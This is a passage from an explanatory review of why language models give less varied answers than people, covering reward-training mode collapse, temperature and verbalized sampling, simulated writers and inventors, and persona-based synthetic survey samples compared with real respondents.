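where both averages are over the trained model's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The quantity r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer, which gives

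q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1. Now suppose that all the answers are equally good, but raters add a bonus of α log p(y) for typicality. Putting this bonus into the formula gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β)

The exponent is greater than 1, so likely answers gain at the expense of unlikely ones.

As an example, take a model that compares time to a river 50 percent of the time, to a thief 30 percent and to a sandwich 20 percent. Let α be 0.6 and β be 0.2, which makes the exponent 4. Raising 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fourth power gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0722, gives 86.6, 11.2 and 2.2 percent. The same calculation for other settings gives:

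| Rewards and penalty | River | Thief | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Equal rewards, any β | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Typicality bonus, α = 0.6, β = 0.6 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Typicality bonus, α = 0.6, β = 0.2 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| Typicality bonus, α = 0.6, β = 0.1 | 97.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Thief earns 0.1 more, β = 0.1 | 33.0% | 53.8% | 13.2% |
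| Thief earns 0.1 more, β = 0.01 | under 0.01% | 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two pretrained models. But they used average probability per token rather than the probability of a whole answer, so the percentages above are only illustrative.

The last two rows show a cause of narrowing that doesn't involve typicality. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. When the KL penalty is weak, a metaphor that raters like slightly more crowds out the rest. If answers earn equal rewards, they keep their original proportions, so an answer that was rare after pretraining stays rare however good it is.

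*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing pressure to the goal of maximizing average reward. The penalty only resists that pressure. The paper proposes a different reward, one of several training methods that favour variety. Even with the usual reward, though, the penalty keeps rare answers possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best solution gives some probability to every answer that the original model could give. In the table's fifth row, the sandwich still has a probability of 0.16 percent, or about one answer in 600, so someone who asked the model a hundred times would probably never see it.

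Reward training seems to account for less of the narrowing than imitation does in the models that researchers have followed through each stage. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from the open model Tülu 3. The poems' diversity score fell from 45.4 percent after pretraining to 20.8 percent after imitation and 10.8 percent after training on ranked answers. Imitation therefore lowered the score by 24.6 points, and training on ranked answers lowered it by another 10, about half of what was left.

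### What temperature can restore

Sampling at temperature T replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 therefore flattens a distribution, while training with a typicality bonus sharpens it. The exponent in the table's fifth row was 7, so a temperature of 7 would restore the original 50, 30 and 20 percent exactly.

This works only because the example treats each metaphor as a single choice, whereas a real model applies the temperature to every token. A setting high enough to make the sandwich metaphor reappear would also make the model more likely to choose a wrong word at each later step. If the chance of a nonsensical word rose from 0.01 percent to 1 percent per token, the chance of at least one in a 100-token answer would rise from about 1 percent to 63 percent.

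Raising the temperature also makes unlikely answers more likely, whether they are good answers that raters found unfamiliar or bad ones that training rightly suppressed. Raising it further pushes all words towards equal probability, which is not how the original model wrote.

To get more variety without nonsense, the Hivemind researchers tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which discards words far less likely than the top choice. Even then, 61.2 percent of pairs of answers exceeded a similarity of 0.8. The researchers concluded that developers need to change training as well as sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

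Many users can't adjust the temperature. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make answers nearly identical, the answers from 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before. These models included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling instead changes the prompt to ask for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model tends to give the most typical response, which is the most typical joke when the user requests one joke but a varied set when the user requests a distribution. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they are estimates, not the probabilities it computes internally.

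In creative writing, this raised diversity, as measured with embeddings, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary prompts. On Tülu's poems, it recovered about two-thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, while an ordinary prompt recovered 24 percent. A user can also ask for answers with probabilities below a chosen threshold, and lower thresholds gave more variety.

It is less clear that the probabilities matter. People rated pairs of outputs from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

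| Task | One answer per prompt | Five answers per prompt | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for five at once, while nearly all the gain for stories came from also asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. GPT-4o's first hundred answers covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities when the prompt asked for all of them, and 87.2 percent when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered slightly more with probabilities (93.8 percent) than without (92.4 percent).

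The extra variety can also make training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems, trained small models on them, and tested the small models on other problems. The small models averaged 32.8 percent without this training, 30.6 percent after training on problems requested one at a time, and 37.5 percent after training on problems from the best form of verbalized sampling.

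An older study, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that changing the sampling and prompts did not add enough variety to book reviews and code. Newer results are more encouraging, but mostly for short sets of answers. According to *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, methods that add variety to a small set start to produce repeats well before someone on a long search has seen enough. Asking for originality can also just replace the usual common answers with new ones. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 kinds, up from 4 with the plain prompt, but 78 percent of the answers were durian or rambutan.

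At best, these prompts recover the variety in the training text, which can differ from the variety among people. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name American states and give a probability for each, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. By contrast, when the students in Parikh's comparison listed countries, most began with the one they lived in.

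## Creative work by people and by simulated people

A stricter test than these measurements is to give the same task to a group of people and to a model that simulates a similar group. Two such experiments produced opposite results in 2026. In one, simulated writers produced less varied metaphors than real writers at every setting. In the other, simulated inventors proposed more kinds of fitness products than real people did.

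### Metaphors for a boring class

For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) recruited 644 people online. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 different native languages between them. Each person wrote four metaphors in English, describing the most boring class they had sat through, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or show they had seen, and the messiest room they had lived in.

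One group worked without AI. A second group received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then received AI suggestions only for the explanations. Non-native speakers in the two AI groups could work in their own language and have the result translated, and 84 of 228 did.

Dong and Yakura then built a persona for every writer from a questionnaire on age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, social standing, politics and use of AI. Three models took on each persona and wrote the same four metaphors. The researchers measured variety by comparing each metaphor's embedding with the average embedding of the others in its pool, so higher similarity means a less varied pool.

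| Pool | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.42 (native), 0.40 (non-native) |
| People with AI explanations | 0.43 (native), 0.41 (non-native) |
| People with AI metaphors | 0.46 (native), 0.45 (non-native) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, some personas writing in their native language | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all in English | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-27b, all in English | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini, some personas writing in their native language | 0.61 |
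| GPT-4o mini, all in English | 0.70 |

Every simulated pool was less varied than every human pool. If variety is measured as 1 minus similarity, Claude's English pool had 75.3 percent of the variety of the metaphors that people wrote without AI, while metaphors by people who started from AI metaphors had about 93 percent.

Having personas write in their native languages and then translate made the output of all three models more varied, but none reached the human range. Dong and Yakura also varied the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0, but similarity levelled off at about 0.50, still 0.04 above the least varied human pool. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 fell below that level, and at that setting 14.3 percent of its words were gibberish and more than a quarter of its answers broke the required format. Claude, the most varied of the three, doesn't accept temperatures above 1.0, so its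 performance at the higher settings is unknown.

Before collecting data, Dong and Yakura preregistered the three writing conditions and the comparison of native and non-native speakers. They added the simulations later, but this is less of a concern than it might be because the gaps are large and most of the added choices favoured the models.

The title's claim that language models "cannot simulate" human diversity is broader than the experiment supports. None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026, and the GPT-4o mini version dates from July 2024. The personas were also thin. A real writer could remember an actual meal or room, while the model had to invent one from a list of demographic facts.

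### Ninety-nine inventors

Deng and colleagues randomly drew 99 personas from a large public collection that described people by their work and interests, such as an award-winning ink chemist or a father who appreciates ballet. They had GPT-4o invent ten fitness products as each persona, and 99 real people did the same task. The real people's ideas covered 208 of the 810 possible combinations of purpose, need and form.

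| Simulated inventors | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| No persona, with revision | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary people | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary people, with revision | 264 | 274 | 263 |

In the revision procedure, the model lists ten short titles, changes them to be bolder and more different from one another, and only then writes them out. This complements an ordinary persona, which gives each session a different starting point but then keeps the session close to it. With GPT-4o, each further idea added about 0.88 new categories with an ordinary persona, 1.02 without one, and 1.07 with both a persona and revision. A similar procedure did not make people's ideas more varied. In samples of 83, people who revised their ideas covered 184 combinations and those who didn't covered 196, while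 the simulated inventors with both personas and revision covered 240.

The lead may be partly due to the procedure, since the model wrote its revised ideas all at once and people in the main comparison submitted theirs one at a time. When the model also worked one idea at a time, personas with revision still gave the most variety, but their margin over personas alone was smaller.

Newer models don't seem to produce more varied ideas by default. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 of the 28 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten plain sessions of GPT-4o and 4.2 for ten of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. With ordinary personas, GPT-5.6 Sol covered 13.1. A stronger model might therefore have done better in the metaphor experiment, but probably only with better prompts.

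Part of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from how they measured variety. When Deng and colleagues applied the kind of embedding measure that Dong and Yakura used, people scored 11.6 and personas with revision scored 10.1 to 11.3. Since a model's more uniform wording also raises embedding similarity, the 75.3 percent may understate the variety of the simulated writers' ideas. The personas and procedures also differed, and neither team tried the other's method. Together, the results suggest that a well-prompted model can match people's spread across broad kinds of product, though demographic personas alone did not match people's variety in metaphors.

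The number of combinations also does not measure quality. Assigning 990 ideas to the 810 combinations at random would cover about 570 of them, more than twice as many as the people or the best simulated group covered. Deng and colleagues leave open how variety relates to usefulness, so some of the extra combinations may be products that nobody would want.

### Arguments that one writer makes

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with published writers. The researchers collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. Five recent models, each from a different company, answered the same questions. Another model identified each essay's main argument and judged which arguments overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with human annotators 93 percent of the time on whether the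 two arguments were substantially the same.

In the newspaper debates, 65.3 percent of the human arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models' arguments. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same case, but others wrote about religious purification or the futility of trying to control suburban life. The 3.4 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast because the researchers chose one argument to represent each model, which hides any variety among that model's answers.

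They then asked each model for a set of deliberately different essays, with as many essays in the set as there were human writers. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45 percent for GPT-5.5 and 82 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more than the human share. Yet each model matched only 50 to 55 percent of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models matched 73.9 percent. They matched nearly all the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8 percent of those that one person had made.

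It is less clear that people would have done better by this standard. In groups of up to five human writers, only about 35 percent of the arguments resembled another in the group, so a second group might have anticipated less of what the first wrote than a single model did. But editors presumably invite contributors who will disagree, so two groups might overlap more than the members of one group do. Settling this would take a second group of people writing on the same questions.

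A third test came closer to using personas. Each model received a real writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, and wrote an essay from that writer's perspective. The researchers compared the reasons given in 16 debates where several people had defended the same main argument. Of the people's reasons, 41.0 percent were unique, compared with 18.4 percent when one model played the different writers. People more often gave specific support, such as what Hurricane Sandy showed about flood protection, while the models tended towards general principles. The biographies changed the models' reasoning much less than ordinary personas changed the fitness products.

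### Helping people and replacing them

Personas can also help people stay varied, but AI ideas can make their work more alike. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some people see one or five AI plot ideas before writing a short story. Readers rated these stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other. Without AI, stories averaged 89.96 out of 100 for similarity to the rest of their group. The average was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with five. These increases are often reported as 10.7 and 8.9 percent, but those figures fit only as shares of a range of about 8 points.

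Wan and Kalman (2025) noticed in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* that all the plot ideas had come from the same prompt. When they ran that prompt 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91.0. They then created ten personas with different cultures, interests and thinking styles, and had each produce 30 plots. The average similarity between plots from different personas was 82.9. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included aliens who communicate through balloon animals.

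Wan and Kalman analysed 97 stories by people who had access to no plots, one plot or up to five from this pool. The stories' average similarity to their group was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one plot and 90.2 with up to five, so the stories were about as varied with AI plots as without them. The experiment was small, with only a 55 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. But its estimates are precise enough to make increases in similarity as large as those in the 2024 experiment unlikely. A bigger weakness is that no group received plots from the single repeated prompt, so the evidence that the personas made the difference comes from comparing two separate experiments. Wan and Kalman also didn't test whether the new stories were more creative, which was the reason for using AI.

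This result doesn't conflict with Dong and Yakura's, because people wrote every story. The personas only had to give the writers different starting points, and the writers' own memories and habits could add further variety. Simulated writers have to supply all the variety themselves. Ten personas might be plenty for varying where human writers start but far too few for replacing those writers.

Among the human groups in the metaphor experiment, the effect of AI help also depended on what people used it for. Writers who thought of their own metaphors and took only explanations from the AI kept nearly all the variety in their metaphors, but their explanations became more alike. Those who received AI metaphors lost some variety. Without AI, non-native speakers were more varied than native speakers, but this advantage was no longer detectable among writers given AI metaphors. The data can't establish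 that the AI caused the change. The AI suggestions all came from much the same prompt, so Wan and Kalman's remedy might have helped these writers too.

### Whether the variety is useful

A group often needs one excellent idea more than many different ones. Dong and Yakura asked 351 people to rate the human metaphors without telling them who had written which. Non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers' and rated about as highly, so their variety didn't come from poor work. AI metaphors raised the average novelty and surprise ratings of native speakers' metaphors by 4.8 points out of 100, with the largest gains among the weakest metaphors. For non-native speakers, only the weakest metaphors gained. The raters never saw the simulated writers' metaphors, so the experiment doesn't show how the best of those compare with the best human ones.

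Automated ratings are a poor substitute for human ones here. When three models ranked the human metaphors, their rankings correlated only weakly with the human ratings (0.31 to 0.38), and two of the three strongly favoured metaphors written with AI ideas. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with essays. When they compared human essays that made common arguments with human essays that made unique ones, six automated evaluators favoured the common arguments in 59 to 75 percent of debates. Unique arguments may be weaker on average, or the evaluators may mark down whatever is unusual. The study didn't measure the arguments' quality in any other way, so it doesn't show how many of the unique arguments that models missed were worth having.

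One test compared AI panels with people on practical problems, but it is thinly documented. *When Machines Argue*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes work by Hamza Mudassir's start-up, Strategize Labs. Four language models with different personalities debated how to turn round a brewery, and produced four times as much in 10 minutes as MBA students did in 45. A second panel of models handled a harassment case about as well as a British head of human resources, but worse than colleagues from Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Middle East, who raised points about local company culture that the models had missed. The article omits the number of participants and the scoring method, and Mudassir's company specializes in this kind of system. The colleagues' advantage is plausible, since training text can't include local knowledge that nobody has written down, but it needs to be tested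 in a proper experiment.

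## Simulated survey populations

Surveys allow larger comparisons between people and personas than creative tasks do, because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists now also put those questions to synthetic respondents, some to pilot a real survey and others to replace one.

### Making a synthetic sample

Researchers usually start with the profiles of real respondents, so that the sample has the right mix of ages, regions and incomes. A program turns each profile into a persona, adds a multiple-choice survey question, and has the model choose an answer. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) includes a sample prompt for a 47-year-old woman in a Polish town who has 14 years of education, copes on her household's income and cares about nature. The model has to choose one of five answers for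 how worried she is about climate change. Thousands of these answers make up a synthetic sample, which many researchers call a silicon sample.

Researchers differ in whether they give the model a persona's earlier answers. Suchecki and Florès ask every question in a fresh session. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, include up to three earlier answers in each prompt so that later answers can be consistent with them.

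### Scoring it against people

The simplest way to score a synthetic sample is to compare its averages with those of the real sample, such as the share of people who are very worried about the climate. Comparing variances shows whether synthetic answers are as spread out as real ones. Researchers can also compare correlations between questions. In an example from *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), two psychological scales correlate at 0.65 among people and 0.4 in the synthetic sample, an error of 0.25.

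A synthetic sample can pass all these tests without containing anyone who resembles a real person. Suppose a town votes on three proposals, and each resident supports either none of them or exactly two, with all four combinations equally common. In a simulation of the town, each resident supports either exactly one proposal or all three, again with the four combinations equally common. Each proposal has 50 percent support in both the town and the simulation, so the variances match, and the correlations are all zero in both. Yet no simulated resident holds the same set of opinions as any real one.

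Kumagae and Kaneko compare complete sets of answers. For each real respondent, they find the most similar synthetic respondent and measure the distance between the two. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the simulation matches worst. They then divide it by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real respondent and the most similar other real respondent. A score of 1 means that the synthetic sample covers people as well as a second human sample would. Higher scores mean that some people have no close synthetic counterpart. This test is stricter than support coverage on single questions because synthetic respondents must match whole combinations of answers.

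Some measures of correlation cannot detect this problem. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) calculates correlations from the average answers of demographic groups. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of each group would not change the resulting score, even though it would break up every individual's set of opinions.

### Early results for and against

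The idea became popular in 2023, when Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories taken from real American survey participants. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) recounts that the model reproduced how answers varied across many social groups. Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity.

In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' and people's answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center questions. They found that the models' opinions differed systematically from the public's and that some models trained on human feedback leaned left. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues reported that synthetic answers varied less than people's and that results changed with the wording of the prompt and when they ran it.

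Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) showed that models misrepresent and flatten identity groups. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) describes flattening as a loss of variation within a group combined with stronger stereotypes about it. This is worse than a general loss of variety because it makes members of a group look more alike and the groups look more different from each other.

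Synthetic samples can lose most of the variation in human answers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared synthetic samples with World Values Survey data from Singapore. The synthetic answers varied less than people's on every question, with on average only about 24 percent of the human standard deviation. The main partial exception was homosexuality, where the models reproduced much of the real disagreement.

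### Two people with the same profile

The study by Suchecki and Florès helps explain where variety is lost. They built one synthetic respondent from each of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts about their life, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona.

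Suchecki and Florès used regression to predict answers from the 31 attributes, separately for the people and for each model. The variance that the regression can predict reflects differences in those attributes. The rest comes from whatever the attributes leave out, which for people includes personal history, passing moods and mistakes in filling in the form. The table gives each variance as a share of the total variance in people's answers.

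| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that follows the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Effective dimensions, out of 15 | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

A persona shaped the models' answers two to three times as much as the same facts shaped people's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

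If survey respondents rated how religious they are from 0 to 10, the standard deviation might be 2.5 points. The difference between two independent answers has twice the variance of one answer, so two people picked at random would typically differ by 2.5 × √2, or 3.5 points. In the study, sharing all 31 attributes leaves an average of 80.8% of the variance unexplained. At that average, two Polish women with identical profiles would typically differ by 2.5 × √(2 × 0.808), or 3.2 points, only slightly less than the random pair.

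A simulation would give Anna and Ewa the same prompt, so their answers could differ only by chance. To measure that chance variation, Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 personas through GPT-5-mini three times. The variance between runs of the same persona was 0.098, so the simulated Anna and Ewa would typically differ by 2.5 × √(2 × 0.098), or 1.1 points. Rerunning a persona therefore restores only 12 percent of the individual variance that the profile leaves out, which is 0.808.

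It also restores the wrong kind of variation. Anna may be less religious than Ewa because she fell out with her priest years ago, and that would probably affect her answers next month and to related questions. A deviation between runs has no such history, so it can vanish on the next run and doesn't carry over to other questions.

The models exaggerate many of the differences between people with different profiles. Both models' answers about whether children should learn obedience varied more with the persona than people's answers varied for all reasons combined. One attribute, how much the persona valued following rules, accounted for 67 percent of the persona's influence on GPT-5-mini's answers. On a question about personal responsibility for climate change, whether the persona cared for nature accounted for 62 percent of the persona's influence on GPT-5-mini. Among people, that attribute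 accounted for only 25 percent of the profile's influence, and country mattered more.

When the same few values drive the answers to many questions, those answers are correlated, and the number of effective dimensions measures how strongly. It uses the same formula as the effective number of advisers, with the 15 questions replacing the advisers and the average squared correlation between answers replacing the error correlation. The study's figures imply a typical correlation of about 0.20 between people's answers to two questions, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for the models. A few answers therefore predict the rest much better for a synthetic respondent than for a person.

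Removing the most influential persona attributes does not restore the missing variety. For each question, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three attributes that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers. The variance explained by the persona fell by about half, but the answers became more uniform, with the share going to the most popular option rising from 45 to 55 percent.

Survey noise could explain why people seem less predictable than GPT-5-mini only if it made up more than three-quarters of the variation in answers to a typical question. A stronger objection is that the study used two fairly weak models and one style of prompt, which told them to play a consumer and always listed the personal values last.

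### Why averages can survive the loss of variety

A simulated population can match human averages without matching human variation. Suppose a simulator replaced each respondent with the exact average answer for their profile. It would get the national average right, along with the average for every group that the profiles define, because differences between people with the same profile cancel out in an average. But its answers would have only 19.2% of the human variance, since the other 80.8% lies within profiles.

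Like this simulator, the two models follow the typical answer more closely than real people do. Their answers correlated much less with those of the actual person behind each persona, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression fitted to other people's answers reached 0.44 with the same 31 attributes, so the models also did not use the profile as well as possible.

Their averages were also off, typically by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. For example, the synthetic respondents were too interested in politics. A fifth of the real people said they were not at all interested, but the models gave that answer only 0.1 percent of the time. A simulated population that lacks individual variety can still have accurate averages, but it won't always.

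Total variance can also mislead. Gemini's was fairly close to the human level, at 87 percent, because exaggerated differences between types of people made up for much of the missing variation between individuals. Differences between types accounted for about 71 percent of Gemini's variance, compared with 19 percent of the human variance.

Synthetic samples do best at ranking options. Suchecki and Florès describe a method that the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive for testing ideas for personal-care products. In 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked ideas by people's intention to buy them about 90 percent as reliably as repeating the human survey would. Its answers were also spread realistically across the scale. One of the companies that developed it had an interest in the result, but the result is plausible because ranking averages doesn't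 require the simulation to get any individual right.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested 42 questions in 30 countries. Suchecki and Florès report that telling the model which country a respondent lived in raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The match between simulated and real individuals remained negligible, and it was no better on questions where the country averages matched well.

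### When a profile adds little, or too much

Giving a model a persona doesn't always improve its answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, first with eight demographic facts about each respondent and then without them.

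| Model | Exact matches without a persona | Exact matches with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have been 27.3 percent accurate. Personas mostly shifted errors from some groups to others. With Llama, for example, accuracy rose from 32.9 to 36.2 percent for the least educated respondents and fell from 36.3 to 34.0 percent for Christians outside the main denominations. Both groups were small, so these changes may be partly due to chance. The models are also among the weakest in this research, and their personas didn't include values, which influenced the models most in the European study.

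In one study, language models understated how much experts' views vary, even though those views are better documented than most people's. Shi and Haupt built personas for 277 professional philosophers from their specialisms, interests and education. Six models, plus a retrained version of one of them, answered 100 philosophical questions for each persona. The philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' did. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every persona.

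The models also gave simulated specialists the views associated with their field. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, support for an Aristotelian account of practical reason was 26 percentage points higher among specialists in ancient philosophy than among other philosophers. In the synthetic samples, the gap averaged 69 points. Some stereotypes were accurate. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion believe in God, for example, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that pattern.

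These results probably overstate the collapse a little. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all random variation. The philosophers also skipped 81 percent of the questions, so the comparison covers only those they chose to answer.

Shi and Haupt retrained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer real philosophers' answers from an earlier survey over the opposite answers. This brought the overall pattern of correlations between questions closer to the human one, but made the answers to each question even less varied. On 15 questions, the retrained model gave the same answer for all 277 philosophers.

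### Comparison with a statistical formula

Statisticians could generate imaginary respondents long before language models existed. One method, the Gaussian copula, starts with the distribution of answers to each question in a real survey and the correlation between answers to each pair of questions. It then draws random sets of answers that fit both, without using any information about what the questions mean.

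*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 language models with this formula, using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. The models received 11 facts about each of 100 employees, and the formula used the answers of the other 163. A combined score measured how well the results matched the real distribution of answers, the correlations and three other properties, with 1 as a perfect match. The best model scored 0.81 and the formula 0.82. The real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89 against the full sample.

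This is a respectable result for the model, which had no access to anyone's survey answers. But it is weak evidence of substitution, because the formula gets its variety from 163 people who filled in the questionnaire. A simple program could also tell any model's answers from real ones almost perfectly. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on synthetic answers and used it to predict real people's answers, its predictions were worse on average than always guessing the mean.

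Language models did worse than simpler methods on Kumagae and Kaneko's measure of coverage. One of these methods picks each answer at random in the right proportions, without regard to the respondent's other answers, so a simulated respondent may answer one question like a staunch Democrat and the next like a staunch Republican.

| Source of respondents | Coverage score, World Values Survey | Coverage score, American election survey |
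|---|---|---|
| A second sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent random answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The comparison favours the statistical methods because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people the synthetic sample had to cover. When they corrected the models' answers to match the human distribution on each question, the models outperformed the independent answers but not the copula.

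Some models simulated only a narrow range of typical people and did not cover the rest of the population. Others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Raising the temperature made this second problem worse and barely changed coverage. Stronger models from OpenAI and Google had better coverage in most tests, but still less than the copula, and their simulated respondents skewed further towards typical people.

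Generating more respondents is an inefficient remedy. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 people, three open models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey. If the trend continued, they would need at least half a million synthetic respondents to cover those 100 people as well as another 100 people would.

### Giving simulated people stable differences

If a short profile leaves out most of what makes people differ, a better simulation has to supply those differences another way. Some researchers use interviews or long records of individual people, and others evolve personas until their answers vary more. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, use political science to invent the missing differences.

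In three American surveys, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among synthetic respondents as among people. Party loyalty also explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance among synthetic respondents. GPT-6.1 Sol, by far the strongest of the three models tested, was the most extreme on both measures, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

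The models simulated a population of committed partisans, but political scientists have argued since the 1960s that most people don't hold a consistent ideology. They form opinions issue by issue, and only those who follow politics closely tend to adopt their party's whole programme.

Adding randomness weakens the excess correlations, but it makes each simulated person unreliable. When real people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, they switched sides in 8.1 percent of cases. Synthetic respondents from the open model Qwen switched in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases under the usual remedies, which included higher temperatures, longer backstories and instructions to be diverse. A researcher who surveyed them twice could mistake the extra switching for real changes of opinion.

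Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting quirks. They randomly assign how closely the persona follows politics, which values matter to it, and on which issues it is more liberal or more conservative than others in its party. Personas who follow politics closely don't differ from their party in this way, while those who rarely follow it differ on many issues. A program then makes each persona's answers more consistent and adjusts the totals to match published poll results, both overall and for each party.

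With this method, Qwen's respondents switched sides in 7.4 percent of cases. Bang and colleagues also compared methods after adjusting them to be almost as consistent as people. Their personas then had the most realistic correlations in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. On one survey with Qwen, the error in the correlations was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second human sample. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies did not have the same effect, so longer descriptions alone don't explain the gain.

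The method worked less well on GPT-6.1 Sol, where an existing method produced more realistic correlations once both matched the poll results for each party. The new personas also overreacted to how news-style texts framed an issue. Their opinions moved by 0.31 to 0.48 standard deviations, while real people's opinions moved by an average of 0.10.

Bang and colleagues do not claim to reproduce individuals, and they advise against replacing a survey with a simulated public. Their random draws can make the right number of Republicans unusually liberal on taxes, but they can't show how those Republicans would explain their views. The method also depends on researchers to name each issue in the persona, because deviations on one issue don't carry over to others, and on polls of real people to set the totals.

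## Simulations built from records of individuals

Two people with the same short profile can differ almost as much as two strangers, so the obvious remedy is to tell the model more about each person. The prompt for a digital twin replaces the short profile with a long record, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of questionnaire answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin "by design a lossy representation", because no record captures a whole person. How much a twin loses seems to depend on how different the new question is from anything in the record.

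### A thousand interviews

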